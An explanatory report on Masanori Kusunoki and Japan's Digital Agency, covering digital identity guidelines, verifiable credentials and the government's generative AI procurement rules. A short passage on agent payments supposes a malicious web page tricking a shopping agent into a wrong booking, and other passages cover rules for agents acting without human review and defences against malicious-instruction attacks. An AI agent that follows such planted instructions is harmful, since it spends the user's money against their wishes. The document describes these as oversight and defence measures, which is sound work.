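# Masanori Kusunoki on generative AI use in the Japanese government

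## Kusunoki's career and role at the Digital Agency

Masanori Kusunoki (楠正憲) is a Japanese engineer who worked for Microsoft and Yahoo Japan, advised the national government on information technology from 2012, and later moved to the Digital Agency (デジタル庁). The agency builds the computer systems that Japanese ministries share and leads the civil service's adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. His posts and the authority they gave him partly determine how much weight his views on that adoption deserve.

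### From private companies to government systems

According to the profile *Kusunoki Masanori* on nippon.com, a multilingual site about Japan, Kusunoki earned a degree in economics at Kanagawa University and worked at the Internet Research Institute, Microsoft and Yahoo Japan. In 2017 he became chief technology officer (CTO) of Japan Digital Design, a financial technology company in the MUFG banking group. A 2019 speaker profile from FIN/SUM, a financial technology conference in Tokyo, gives the same sequence and year. Neither profile dates his time at Microsoft or Yahoo Japan.

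Alongside these jobs, he served from 2012 as an executive adviser to the government's chief information officer, who coordinated the ministries' information technology before the Digital Agency existed. He still held that role in 2019, so it overlapped with his job as CTO of Japan Digital Design for at least about two years. According to the FIN/SUM profile, he helped build the infrastructure behind the social security and tax number system, known as My Number, which gives every resident of Japan a personal number.

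That experience is directly relevant to digital identity, the means by which a person or organisation proves online who they are. So is the post Kusunoki took up in 2015 as a representative director of OpenID Foundation Japan, which promotes a technical standard that lets people sign in to one service with an account they hold at another. In the same year he became a policy adviser on information technology to the city of Fukuoka.

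Much of the rest of his record before the agency concerns blockchain, a way to keep one shared ledger across many computers. He advised the Japan Blockchain Association from 2016. From 2017 he convened the Japanese committee that contributes to ISO/TC 307, the international committee for blockchain standards, and in 2019 he joined the board of an association of cryptocurrency exchanges. The FIN/SUM conference listed sessions on ledger technology for financial markets, repeated thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, and cybersecurity for financial companies. The two profiles document expertise in identity, security and large shared systems. Neither mentions generative AI, but both describe his career before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

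Kusunoki also advised Tokyo's government, which reappointed him on 1 April 2020 as one of ten outside advisers on growth strategy and the use of information technology. Its list, 東京都's *成長戦略及びＩＣＴ利活用推進に関するアドバイザー（デジタルトランスフォーメーションフェロー）* (2020), still gives his position as CTO of Japan Digital Design. The Digital Agency opened seventeen months later. Accounts of his career usually then place him in senior posts there, including CTO, but it is unconfirmed when he became CTO or whether he holds the post in December 2026.

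### What the Digital Agency does

The Covid-19 pandemic exposed the problems that led to the agency's creation. Public health reporting of positive cases still relied on fax machines, rules requiring a personal seal on documents hindered remote work, and national and local government systems did not work together. The national government described these failures in a planning outline and proposed a new body headed by the prime minister. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (東京都) included the outline in papers for a forum of information officers.

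The proposed agency would have leverage over other ministries through its power to issue formal recommendations to them and its control of a centralised budget for national information systems. It would build and run the most important systems itself. It would also take over the planning of My Number, work with municipalities on standardising their systems, and set policy on identity and on the public registers that different offices share. The government expected the agency to start with about 500 staff, including some part-time hires.

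The agency opened on 1 September 2021. It describes itself in its guide for graduate recruits, *新卒採用案内* (デジタル庁, 2026), as the control tower for Japan's digital society, working with ministries, local governments and companies. It does this mainly through the priority plan (重点計画), a government-wide programme with timetables for each ministry. The agency regularly checks the plan's progress.

Besides steering other bodies, the Digital Agency builds and operates common platforms, such as the Government Cloud and the identity authentication system, according to an October 2025 outline of its staffing plan (デジタル庁, 2025). In the outline, the agency said it wanted to move away from ministries' dependence on vendors and from custom systems that were unstandardised and not very convenient. To do this, it combines permanent officials and staff on loan from ministries and municipalities with many specialists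 from private companies. Kusunoki's engineering background fits that last group well.

In *各府省庁DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2025), a list of requests to other ministries dated 12 May, the Digital Agency (デジタル庁) asked them to set up structures for both using and governing AI. It made the request in the context of a staffing crisis. Between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2024, applications for the general civil service examination fell by 32 per cent, from 35,640 to 24,240. Applications for the examination that leads to senior careers fell by 25 per cent, from 24,297 to 18,333. The agency concluded that ministries could hardly go on assigning so many people to maintaining information systems.

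The Digital Agency also produces much more modest work, such as Harunobu, a free tool that scores out of 100 how easily computers and AI can read a spreadsheet. The digital minister, Furukawa, presented it on 2 November 2026. A table loses ten points for merged cells, 日本時事新聞 reported in *デジタル庁の「Harunobu」、Excelの機械可読性を100点満点で採点 セル結合は10点減点* (2026).

### The CTO, the minister and the teams in charge of AI

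The Digital Agency has had a CTO post since it was founded. デジタル庁's *新たな推進体制について* (2021), a set of slides on the agency's structure from September 2021, lists the CTO alongside four other specialist chiefs, responsible for architecture, products, design and information security. The chart in デジタル庁 (2026) shows eight such posts as of 11 May 2026. The agency no longer had a design chief, but had added chiefs for cloud, public relations, strategy and analytics.

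These charts show posts without naming the people in them, so they do not show when Kusunoki became CTO or whether he still is. His name is missing from the attendance list for the 10 March 2026 meeting of the advisory board, the experts who advise ministries on generative AI projects that may carry high risk. That does not establish that he had left the post, because he could have missed the meeting or had no seat at it.

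The agency's charts also do not list the CTO's powers. It is reasonable to guess that these are similar to those of a CTO in a private company, who usually has the final say on which technologies the company builds on. The charts do show how the agency organises its specialists. In the 2021 slides, engineers, designers, security experts and project managers sit in separate pools, and each product or project draws people from them according to the skills it needs. The English chart, Digital Agency's *Organizational Structure (Overview)* (2026), shows a similar arrangement called the Experts Unit, whose specialisms include identity, cloud, data and engineering.

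Alongside the specialist chiefs, the agency has directors-general (統括官), career-level heads who each run one of its large groups. A description of Kusunoki as a senior official at the agency could refer to either kind of post. デジタル庁's *マイナンバー制度及び国と地方のデジタル基盤抜本改善ワーキンググループ* (2022) gives the March 2022 membership of a working group on reforming My Number and the systems that national and local government share. The director-general for common digital functions and the chiefs for architecture and products were full members. The CTO of the time was only an observer, although the subject was central to digital identity.

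Legal authority over the Digital Agency rests with posts other than the CTO. The prime minister heads the agency, and the digital minister directs its work and supervises its staff on the prime minister's behalf. Yamada Taro, who served as the agency's parliamentary vice-minister, listed these duties from the agency's founding law in taroyamada.jp's *デジタル大臣政務官 兼 内閣府大臣政務官 に拝命しました* (2022). Under the same law, the デジタル監, the agency's top official below the politicians, advises the minister on important matters and keeps the agency's work in order. The CTO is not among the posts whose duties Yamada listed from the law.

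The official English title of the デジタル監 is Vice-Minister for Digital Transformation, Chief Officer of Digital Agency. In March 2026 the holder was Misumi Ikuo, who trained in precision engineering and, according to Digital Agency's *MISUMI Ikuo*, joined the trade ministry in 1987. Matsumoto Hisashi, a doctor by training, was the agency's minister in May 2026, and Furukawa had replaced him by October. According to Digital Agency's *MATSUMOTO Hisashi*, Matsumoto was also responsible for cybersecurity, regulatory reform and the civil service system while he was minister.

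The agency's groups are responsible for AI day to day. In the May 2026 chart, a team for coordinating AI implementation (AI実装総括) belongs to the strategy and organisation group, which also handles law, data strategy and the agency's own administration. In a chart of 1 November 2025, デジタル庁 (2025) gave the task of shaping the government's rules on buying and using AI to a different group, the one that serves ministries, and within it to the team that supports their information systems. The procurement guideline is part of this work.

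The Digital Agency also has a chief information security officer, Saka Akira, who came from the National Police Agency and worked on the Tokyo Olympics. He assumes that intruders will get in and aims for systems that can withstand them, according to 柳谷's (2026) interview with him, *東京五輪→デジタル庁のセキュリティトップへ､｢侵入前提として強靱性を追求｣する警察庁出身CISOの手腕*. The interview also covered the government's own AI.

A CTO could influence the government's AI rules and AI programme through technical advice, the choice of platforms, or persuasion in meetings. But the title alone is not evidence that Kusunoki wrote the rules or ran the programme. Showing that would require a document or a speaker connecting him to a particular decision.

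### The AI Act, the AI Basic Plan and the review of 2026

The agency's AI work takes place under the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, usually called the AI Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May 2025. The Act's main obligations fall on the government, which must draw up a basic plan for AI. A headquarters under the prime minister coordinates policy, and the Act directs the state to make active use of AI in its own administration. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. It bans no type of AI system and requires no licence or prior safety test. The government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and offer guidance or advice. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply to AI and carry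 penalties.

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under this law in December 2025. Its four broad aims are to speed up the use of AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, take a lead in AI governance, and adapt society and work to it. As a Cabinet plan, it directs ministries and creates no new duties for companies. For civil servants, the plan makes using AI a government policy, so the rules ministries set for themselves matter more.

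In 2026 the government gave the Digital Agency a larger role in this policy. On 7 July the chief cabinet secretary, Kihara, announced that an existing council on digital reform of administration and public finance would become a council on AI and digital reform (AI・デジタル改革推進会議), and that its secretariat would move to the Digital Agency. In remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸, *デジタル行財政改革会議*, 2026), Kihara said the purpose was to put one body in charge of carrying out digital and AI reform, including changes to regulation. The agency would thus coordinate AI across society as well as inside ministries.

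The new council first met on 22 October 2026. Kihara asked for an interim summary by the end of the year covering a concrete picture of government, industry and daily life in 2030 once AI has transformed them, principles for reform, and ways to put AI to use faster. According to 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), Kihara also told Furukawa to proceed with a review of AI-related law, including the AI Act, to establish "trustworthy AI", and to strengthen the government's AI Safety Institute. Other ministers received tasks on robots, labour shortages and outdated regulation.

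Kihara did not say whether the review should add binding duties or penalties to the Act. The government appears to have put adoption first, since it left the details of stronger AI governance until after the new year. Until the review produces firmer rules, the detailed limits on how Japanese officials may use generative AI come mostly from the government's own internal rules. Kusunoki's public comments on regulation come at a time when the national law relies on cooperation and its revision has only just begun.

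## What Kusunoki has said about generative AI, regulation and digital identity

The main first-hand source for Kusunoki's views is a keynote he gave on 23 October 2025 about digital trust, meaning the ways to confirm online who someone is and whether data is genuine. His slides, 楠 (2025), *Digital Trustをめぐる最近の課題とデジタル庁の取組*, are on the website of the Japan Network Security Association. They cover digital identity at length and AI agents briefly, but include very little on civil servants' use of generative AI. He may have said more in the talk than the slides show.

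Much of the talk presented government policy. One slide matches almost word for word an outline that the Digital Agency (デジタル庁) prepared for a meeting on 30 September 2025, and others set out what the agency planned to do next. It makes sense to treat the arguments as the agency's, presented by the official responsible for them, unless Kusunoki has made them elsewhere in a personal capacity.

### His post and his part in Gennai

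In the slides, Kusunoki introduced himself as a director-general and head of the group for common digital functions, and wrote that he had been a director-general since the agency opened in 2021. The only CTO post in his career summary is at Japan Digital Design, not the agency, which may be the source of the confusion about his post at the agency. If he already led the same group in March 2022, he was a full member of that year's working group on My Number, not its observer. He also gave dates missing from his older profiles, writing that he joined Microsoft in 2002 and Yahoo Japan, where he headed the identity division, in 2012.

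His duties at the agency included the My Number law, the law on electronic signatures and "new technologies", under which he included AI implementation. He named Gennai (源内), the agency's generative AI platform for civil servants, among the systems he had worked on building. This is direct evidence that he took part in the AI programme, but it is not very specific, because Gennai comes at the end of a list of about a dozen systems, including a Covid-19 contact app and the national vaccination records, and he did not describe his share of the work. The agency's August 2025 report on Gennai came from an AI team in the strategy and organisation group, which he did not head.

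Kusunoki was also a member of the inter-ministry AI strategy meeting on 14 May 2025, two weeks before the Diet passed the AI Act, according to 内閣府's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第2回）議事要旨* (2025). The meeting had many members and lasted half an hour, so few could have spoken for long. On 13 January 2026 he attended the advisory board on high-risk government AI projects, where the agenda included a plan for revising the procurement guideline and Government AI, the programme that includes Gennai. The attendance list in デジタル庁's *第2回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026) still lists him as a director-general. He missed the March meeting, where the board discussed the draft revision itself, but two other directors-general attended, according to デジタル庁's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). Attending gave Kusunoki a chance to influence these decisions but doesn't show what he thought of them.

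### Generative AI in government work

Kusunoki did not specify in the slides which government tasks suit generative AI, but the agency had done so two months earlier in its report on staff use (デジタル庁, 2025). It argued that a shrinking population made AI unavoidable if public services were to continue, and that promoting its use and managing its risks had to go together. Its examples were tools that search past answers to the Diet and help with legal research. Kusunoki's job was to help carry out that policy, but that is weak evidence of his own opinion of it.

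Kusunoki identified the format of official documents as one practical obstacle. Government offices often issue digital certificates as PDF files. When an applicant submits one, an official reads it, types the data into another system and may telephone someone to check it. Kusunoki said the PDF format also makes the data harder to use with AI.

Current AI models read PDFs well, which weakens the part of the argument about retyping but not the part about verification. Even if a model extracts every word of a residence record correctly, the words don't show whether a city office issued it. If the record is forged, automation only speeds up the mistake. Kusunoki's proposed remedy, a certificate that a computer can both read and verify, addresses this harder problem.

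The slides do not discuss false output, leaks of confidential information, dependence on AI suppliers or responsibility for an AI system's mistakes. They also include no comments on the risk guidebook or the procurement guideline.

### Rules as a condition for adoption

Kusunoki took no position on AI regulation in the slides, and the talk came a year before Kihara ordered the review of AI law. He did make an argument about regulating another new technology, digitally signed certificates that people keep on their phones. Demand for them was clear, he wrote, but nobody had systematically set out which technical standards to adopt or how to choose between ways of building them. Residence records and national licences therefore remained on paper or in PDFs. He concluded that the agency should work out the necessary safeguards and how to get issuers and companies to adopt them.

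Kusunoki thought the extent of the rules should depend on the document. For certificates from public bodies, he thought the government might have to set standards for issuing, storing and presenting them. His model was the smartphone version of the My Number card, for which the law already requires a minister to approve the programs that send and check the data. For private documents, he raised the possibility of requirements only where the law obliges someone to issue the document, as with tax withholding slips, or where the risk of abuse is high. For the rest, he wanted the agency to clarify what counts as proper use.

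This account of why adoption stalled is plausible, because cities have little reason to issue certificates that banks cannot check, and banks have little reason to build systems to check certificates that no city issues. A common standard gives both a reason to start, though setting it early can lock everyone into a poor design. The Digital Agency's rules on identity checks, as Kusunoki described them, partly address this risk by putting lasting principles in a binding guideline and fast-changing techniques in a separate guide that the agency can revise more often. The agency issued the first edition of that guide, DS-512, on 24 February 2026, within the period he had announced.

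Reading this as a view on AI regulation would go too far. Regulators can write precise requirements for digital signatures because a computer can check a signature and get a definite answer. There is no comparable test for whether a language model's advice is sound.

### What a chip can prove, and what it cannot

The keynote is most useful on the question of how people can prove who they are once AI can imitate them. Many online identity checks rely on pictures. *AI対AI*, by the security company Trend Micro, explains that a customer typically scans a driving licence or passport and takes a photograph of their face, which the system compares with the picture on the document. Some systems also require the customer to blink or move their head, to stop someone using a fake video. The company's research covers how attackers try to get past these checks by using AI to imitate what the camera sees.

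Kusunoki gave phishing and forged identity documents as reasons for revising the agency's guideline on identity checks, and did not mention deepfakes. The revised guideline, DS-511, nevertheless responds to the same problem, because its highest level no longer accepts the appearance of a document as proof. It separates the work into collecting a person's details, checking that the document is genuine and checking that it belongs to the applicant. There are three levels of assurance:

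| Level | How officials may check the document | How they may link it to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Read the data electronically and verify its digital signature | Compare faces in person, compare faces remotely, or check a PIN |
| 2 | Verify a signature, ask a trusted source, or inspect the document in person | Same as level 3 |
| 1 | Any level 2 method, or inspect the document by camera or from a copy | Any level 2 method, or confirm that the applicant can be reached at the stated address |

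The level 3 signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The card's issuer keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the data on the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the data has changed. An image generator that can produce a convincing picture of a card still cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

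A My Number card can also make signatures itself. In September 2025, デジタル庁 planned to include three uses of the physical card in its guide: reading the printed details from the chip, signing documents with a certificate, and logging in with a certificate. For the last two, the holder enters a PIN or password and the chip signs new data with a secret key that never leaves it, so a photograph or a copy of the card's data is useless. The receiving office learns that the real card was present and that the person using it knew the code.

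Kusunoki has pointed out that a PIN check alone cannot detect whether someone has lent their card to another person. A 2021 question-and-answer sheet hosted by the Chubu Economic Federation likewise explains that the card's public certification service does not compare the holder's face with the photograph, though it describes the service as generally the stronger method. "Stronger" here means harder to forge, which does little to stop a cardholder from handing over both the card and the PIN.

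Kusunoki suggested that officials consider adding a face check where they could not accept the risk of people lending their cards. This works well at a counter. Online, it brings back the problem the chip was supposed to solve, because the face arrives as video, which AI can fake. Comparing the applicant with the photograph stored in the chip rules out a doctored photograph on the card, but not a doctored live image. A remote face check is therefore useful as an extra barrier, but poor as the only defence against a borrowed card. The chip also cannot detect when a cardholder has been deceived, for example by a cloned voice on the telephone, into using their own card and code to approve a transaction that benefits a criminal.

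Kusunoki's slides deal with part of this danger under authentication, the check that a returning user is the person who registered. The highest level requires every user to use a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey or a chip card with a PIN. The middle level only requires agencies to offer and recommend such a method. A passkey is a secret key held on a device, and it works only with the website where the user registered it. Someone running a fake site can trick a user into typing in a one-time code and then pass it on to the real site, but cannot do this with a passkey. This technical protection stays the same even if AI makes the fake site or message more persuasive, but users can still be talked into approving something on the real site.

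### Why the strictest check is not always the right one

The guideline tells ministries to weigh security against the purpose of the service, fairness, privacy and ease of use, and Kusunoki did not argue for maximum security everywhere. If a service requires a smartphone, for example, officials must consider whether that is fair to people without one. If an identity check would stop people from getting what the service provides, they should look for an alternative or make an exception.

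Officials choose a level by first considering the harm an impostor could do. The risk is high if the victim could lose a subsidy for a long time, medium if they could briefly lose the use of a qualification, and low if they would only need a new account. A serious privacy breach, or the use of a false identity to commit other crimes, counts as high risk regardless of the effect on the victim's entitlements. This sensibly avoids putting every applicant through a check that only some services need. But if AI makes forgery cheap, a criminal can attack thousands of low-risk accounts at once, and the total harm may be large even when each victim suffers only an inconvenience.

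When the guideline first took effect in 2019, level 1 meant no identity check. The revision made it a simple check and extended the rules to face-to-face procedures. But the guideline covers only the national government's dealings with people and companies. It does not apply to municipalities, private companies or officials' internal work, so it does not govern the banks and cryptocurrency exchanges where many of the camera checks that Trend Micro studied take place.

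The revised guideline also favors a design in which one trusted identity provider checks the person and passes the result to other services, so people do not have to prove their identity again for each one. Each service must confirm, among other things, that the result came from the expected provider, answers its own request and has not expired. The design also makes the provider an attractive target, since an attacker who deceives it could enter every service that relies on it.

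### Making documents prove their own origin

Kusunoki applied the same cryptography to documents in general. He wrote that a PDF of a residence record is easy to edit or copy, and that an impostor could use one to take out a loan or open a bank account. He favoured the verifiable credential (VC), which is machine-readable data with its issuer's digital signature. A city or university would issue the credential, and its owner would keep it in a digital wallet on a phone and present it when necessary. The owner could reveal only part of it, such as the fact that they are old enough to buy alcohol.

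According to Kusunoki, municipalities issue up to about 55 million copies of residence records a year, and parents need up to about 2.7 million employment certificates for nursery places. Officials could check signed versions automatically and make fewer telephone calls, but these figures don't measure how much time they would save. Kusunoki noted that the government had not decided to convert the documents in his examples.

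Japan had already tried the technology with Covid-19 vaccination certificates. People proved their identity with a My Number card, received a signed certificate and kept it in an app. But they could present it only in person, so the trial did not test the online, automatic checks that are supposed to bring most of the benefit.

A valid signature indicates who issued a credential and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its contents are true. If an employer signs a false statement about someone's working hours, the signature will still be valid. Kusunoki mentioned a criminal case in which an unregistered business sold invalid certificates for skills training. Such a business could sign its certificates too, so whoever receives one also needs a reliable way to check which issuers are authorized to issue it. He included checks on issuers among the safeguards that the agency's experts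 would study.

Copying is another weakness, since a copy of a signed file still has a valid signature. The usual safeguard ties the credential to a secret key in the owner's phone, which must sign a new message each time the owner presents the credential. Kusunoki also listed this safeguard and measures to stop organisations from pooling credentials to track someone. He warned that people could become unable to use their credentials if an issuer or wallet company withdrew, or if they changed phones, and suggested ways to reissue and transfer them. This warning is the closest he came to discussing dependence on suppliers, and it concerned wallets rather than AI models.

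The agency also planned a trial with the European Union, whose member states must offer their citizens digital wallets under a law published in 2024. A Japanese university would issue a signed record of study to a visiting European student, and the student's home university would verify it. Japanese students would bring records back from Europe in the same way. The trial was meant to test whether signatures can be trusted between places with different laws and technical systems. This matters for detecting forged diplomas because documents from abroad are the hardest for a university to judge by appearance.

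Kusunoki offered no method for authenticating voices, photographs or video. A publisher could sign a recording with the same kind of key, which would help people confirm where it came from. The signature would not prove that the recorded events happened, and most genuine recordings would still be unsigned.

### AI agents acting for people

Near the end of the talk, Kusunoki discussed AI agents that shop or book travel for their users. His example was the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed with payment and technology companies and announced in September 2025. A user asks an agent to buy a product and issues a mandate, a signed credential that records the request. Before taking payment, the shop verifies the mandate to confirm that the user authorised the agent to act. Kusunoki said this use of credentials was still developing.

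The protection depends on how narrow the mandate is. The shop can refuse anything else if the mandate specifies a product and a maximum price, but almost any booking could fit a mandate for "a pleasant holiday". A malicious web page might also trick an agent into choosing the wrong hotel, and the user's signature would still be valid. After a bad purchase, the mandate would help establish what the user had approved, but the user, the shop and the agent's developer would still need a rule for deciding who pays.

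## The government's rules for using generative AI

Japanese officials who buy or use generative AI work mainly under the procurement guideline, DS-920, which replaced a much shorter 2023 agreement between ministries. Both documents set out what officials must do and who is responsible. Only audits, incident reports and records of use could show whether officials comply and whether the risks have fallen.

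### The 2023 agreement

The government began work on common rules within five months of ChatGPT's release. On 24 April 2023, a new inter-ministry group called the AI Strategy Team met, with precautions for using ChatGPT and similar services first on its agenda. The minutes list Kusunoki, a director-general at the Digital Agency, among the members present. He therefore attended a discussion shortly before the agreement on the rules, but this is not evidence that he drafted them.

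Two weeks later, on 8 May, the executive committee of the government's council for promoting a digital society took up the agreement. It did so in writing, according to the Digital Agency's *The 8th Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2023).

The agreement's central rule barred officials from entering information that needs to stay confidential into services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms, as with ChatGPT at the time. In a draft of the September revision, デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第２版）（案）* (2023), the committee explained that a ministry usually cannot get the supplier of such a service to change its security or its handling of data, so the service will generally fall short of the government's security requirements.

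The current guideline keeps this rule, with narrow exceptions. Even for harmless material, a ministry must decide in advance which tasks are suitable, and an authorised official must approve each application after looking at its purpose and users. The restriction depends on the contract, so a ministry may put confidential data into the same language model if it buys access through a cloud service with adequate security.

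The second version, dated 15 September 2023, assumed that each ministry was already managing risks under its own security policy. That October the AI Strategy Team's secretariat wrote a guide for ministries, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024), which a lawyer's website later reproduced. Its list of questions indicates that ministries had to report their plans to the team. It also mentions conditions such as telling people that a service uses generative AI, limiting the first users to officials, and logging prompts and answers.

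The revision of 25 March 2025 was administrative. デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025) explains that ministries would now report to the executive committee of a new inter-ministry council on AI strategy, which the government had set up in December 2024, instead of to the AI Strategy Team. The procurement guideline replaced this version two months later.

### What the guideline covers

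The Digital Agency drew up the first edition of the guideline for adoption on 27 May 2025. It covered only AI that generates text with a large language model. If a system produced both text and images, the rules applied to the text. The revision of 12 June 2026 extended the detailed rules to systems that take text or speech as input and produce text, images or speech.

The revision put some other systems under lighter rules. These include systems that take in images or video, systems that generate video, and AI agents, which the guideline defines as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously towards a goal. Ministries must include these systems in their inventories, judge their risk and report any incidents involving them, but the guideline sets no specific requirements for building or buying them.

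This leaves a sizeable gap. Leading models now routinely accept images, and agents can do more damage than chatbots because they take actions as well as answer questions. If a ministry lets people upload photographs to a text chatbot, the detailed rules, read literally, may not cover that part of the system. However, the guideline advises ministries to use it as a reference for systems it does not cover.

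The rules include one specific to agents, which covers platforms that let officials build their own. The official planning such a platform must either restrict agents that act without anyone judging their output or require staff to report each one before using it.

The guideline does not apply to systems that handle specially designated secrets, protected economic security information or documents classified as secret. It also excludes systems with sensitive information about national security or public order, so many defence and police systems presumably fall outside it. Secrecy laws and security standards still apply to these excluded systems, but the advisory board has no role over them under this guideline. Independent administrative agencies, which carry out public work with some independence from ministries, are expected to act in line with the guideline. Municipalities may use it as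 a reference.

The rules bind officials directly and companies only through contracts. The guideline gives duties to chief AI officers and to the officials who plan, develop or run a system. Ordinary staff follow rules that their ministry draws up from a template. If they share an AI chat within their organisation, for example, it may become an official record that they must manage under the public records law.

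### Why the agency revised it

In its March 2026 proposal to the advisory board, the Digital Agency justified the revision by citing the rapid development of generative AI and its uses, and the possibility of unforeseen risks. It also planned two reference documents for internal government use only, one on intellectual property and one on terms of use for public-facing AI.

The guideline names no individual as its author or the official in charge. Kusunoki's documented connection to the revision is that he attended the board's January 2026 meeting.

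Most of the revised guideline took effect on 1 September 2026. Chief AI officers had to put their own measures in place by 30 June, and the lighter rules on agents and video began on 1 July.

The Digital Agency's tracked changes show that it also removed a long table of AI risks, which the first edition had reproduced from the government's guidelines for businesses. The table divided them into technical risks, such as poisoned training data and false output, and social risks, such as privacy breaches, job losses and disinformation. The new edition keeps a shorter list of dangers for government, including politically biased text, decisions that officials cannot explain, and dependence on one supplier. Because the new edition has a wider scope, it adds two dangers to this list, images that resemble copyrighted works and synthetic voices that resemble famous people.

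### How officials judge whether a project is high-risk

The risk test in the Digital Agency's revised guideline has three factors, down from four in the first edition. Officials consider how serious an error would be, who will use the system, and whether a person judges the output before anyone relies on it.

An error counts as serious if it could affect people's basic rights, safety or property, or do major harm to a company's business. Errors also count as serious in sensitive areas of policy, work that requires a professional licence and decisions that officials must be able to explain in detail. The possible users range from officials in a single ministry to the general public. An intermediate group consists of specified outsiders, such as municipalities and companies, who know enough to judge the AI's answers.

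The guideline gives three examples:

| Use of AI | How serious is an error? | Who uses it? | Does a person judge the output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI influences an administrative decision that could halt a company's business | Serious | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly high risk |
| A registered person searches for suitable public services and follows a link to the right page | Less serious | Specified outsider | Yes | Low risk |
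| AI writes and sends replies to emails | Less serious | Officials in one ministry | No | High risk |

The email example is strict, because the lack of a human check is enough to make the system high-risk even though its subject matter is not serious and only one ministry uses it. The search example is more lenient. It counts members of the public who have registered on a website among those able to judge the answers, although registering does not teach anyone the rules on benefits. A link to the source makes checking possible, but many people will not follow it.

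The agency dropped the factor about whether the system would store or learn from confidential or personal data, but it added other safeguards for such data. Planners must now provide access controls and keep logs of what people enter, what the system answers and who has used it. These duties apply whatever the risk level, which is an improvement. But sensitive data no longer counts towards the test result, so the board may not hear about some systems that hold a lot of it.

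The score sheet is only a guide. Officials are supposed to look at how people will actually use a system, and the chief AI officer makes the final decision. The revision gave that officer slightly more freedom. Under the first edition, officers were to base their decision on the sheet, but now they are to take it into account.

### Chief AI officers and the advisory board

Each ministry's chief AI officer is a senior official, normally the person in charge of its digital work or a deputy. The officer keeps a list of the ministry's AI systems and reports on them to the advisory board about every three months. The officer also writes rules for staff, arranges training and prepares for incidents, and since the revision has had to help with audits of AI systems.

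The officer who manages AI risk also has to promote AI. This creates a conflict of interest, because a high-risk label brings extra work and outside scrutiny to a project that the officer may want to launch quickly. Combining the roles also has an advantage, since an officer who only managed risk could refuse everything.

Two bodies can check the officer's judgement. The advisory board can demand a report on any project, whatever its label. The Digital Agency reviews the ministries' planned AI systems under its legal power to supervise government IT projects, and shares its findings with the board. Both checks work better if the ministry's list is complete and describes each system accurately.

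The board draws its experts from inside and outside government. The Digital Agency is its secretariat, and the AI Safety Institute also has a role. The board advises on projects that may be high-risk, collects good examples and lessons from incidents, and considers changes to the guideline. The guideline gives it no power to stop a project, so a ministry could go ahead against its advice, though it would find that decision hard to explain if something went wrong.

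### Buying a system

A planner first has to decide what kind of contract the ministry needs. If the ministry accepts a supplier's standard terms, the planner compares them with the government's checklists. If the terms conflict with the checklists or leave out something important, the ministry should consider negotiating its own contract.

For confidential data, the ministry should normally choose a cloud service from ISMAP, the government's register of services that have passed a security assessment. A supplier that registers its AI development platform does not have to register each model on it. Registration covers ordinary cloud security, so the planner still has to check for problems such as false answers.

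If a service keeps its servers abroad, officials must consider that the local government could censor or seize data. Under the guideline, they are to seek advice from the National Cybersecurity Office. This follows a February 2025 warning to ministries about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service.

The procurement checklist contains 33 requirements for suppliers. Twenty are standard for all purchases, seven apply only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system, and six earn a bidder extra points. The standard requirements include limits on harmful output, measures against false information and protection from attacks that use malicious instructions. Suppliers must also make it possible to check the basis for an answer, as far as is technically reasonable.

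The checklist suggests ways to meet each requirement. To reduce false answers, for example, a supplier might ask a different model the same factual questions and compare the results. Many government systems search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to the model. For these, the supplier can measure how well the answer matches the passages, and somebody should check that the documents are correct.

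Several suggestions come from the risk guidebook, the Digital Agency's guide to the risks of text-generating AI. The checklist cites an alpha version, an early edition that the agency expects to change. The rules draw on the guidebook's advice about dependence on a supplier, for example. Suppliers often add hidden instructions to a model, while staff accumulate useful prompts and old conversations. If the ministry cannot see the instructions or take the prompts with it, changing supplier becomes expensive, and the existing one can raise its price.

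The checklist takes three remedies for this from the guidebook. The supplier should identify the model and its version, disclose hidden instructions within reason, and let the ministry export its conversations and prompts. The first is a standard requirement, and the other two earn extra points. Another standard requirement, based on other sources, is to design the system so that the ministry can replace the supplier. That makes the software easier to replace but does not guarantee that staff can transfer their prompts to the new system.

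A second checklist has nine items for the contract. Several cover who owns the data and how it may be used, because without a clear clause the supplier may be free to use what officials enter for its own purposes. Others cover what the supplier must do after an incident or a drop in quality.

A supplier may be unable to guarantee, say, 95 per cent accuracy, because the quality of answers depends partly on a model that it may not control. The contract checklist therefore suggests that ministries buy help with improving the answers, and reserve fixed requirements for parts that the supplier can define, such as the user interface or the structure of the prompts.

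Officials may add or drop requirements to suit the project. Applying every requirement to a small trial would be excessive, and an internal tool for searching documents may not need a filter for harmful content. This flexibility makes the rules workable, but it also lets a ministry follow the guideline while leaving out many of the 33 items. To find out what protection a system has, one would need to see its specification and contract.

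### After release

Before release, the planner tests the system against realistic questions and may bring in people to attack it. After release, the officials who run it can check samples of the logs and survey users. They look for poor answers, bias, leaks and use for the wrong purpose. The revision added a duty to retest quality, security and cost before giving users a major new version of the model. This matters because a new model can be better overall and still fail at a task the old one handled well.

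The guideline has a separate procedure for serious harm, or signs of serious harm, from risks particular to generative AI. Examples include discriminatory output, a mistake in transcribed speech that spoils an important record, and a false answer that causes someone a loss. The chief AI officer and the officials who run the system lead the response. The officer reports to the board's secretariat when the incident occurs and again after the response. The secretariat can give advice, and it collects the lessons for other ministries.

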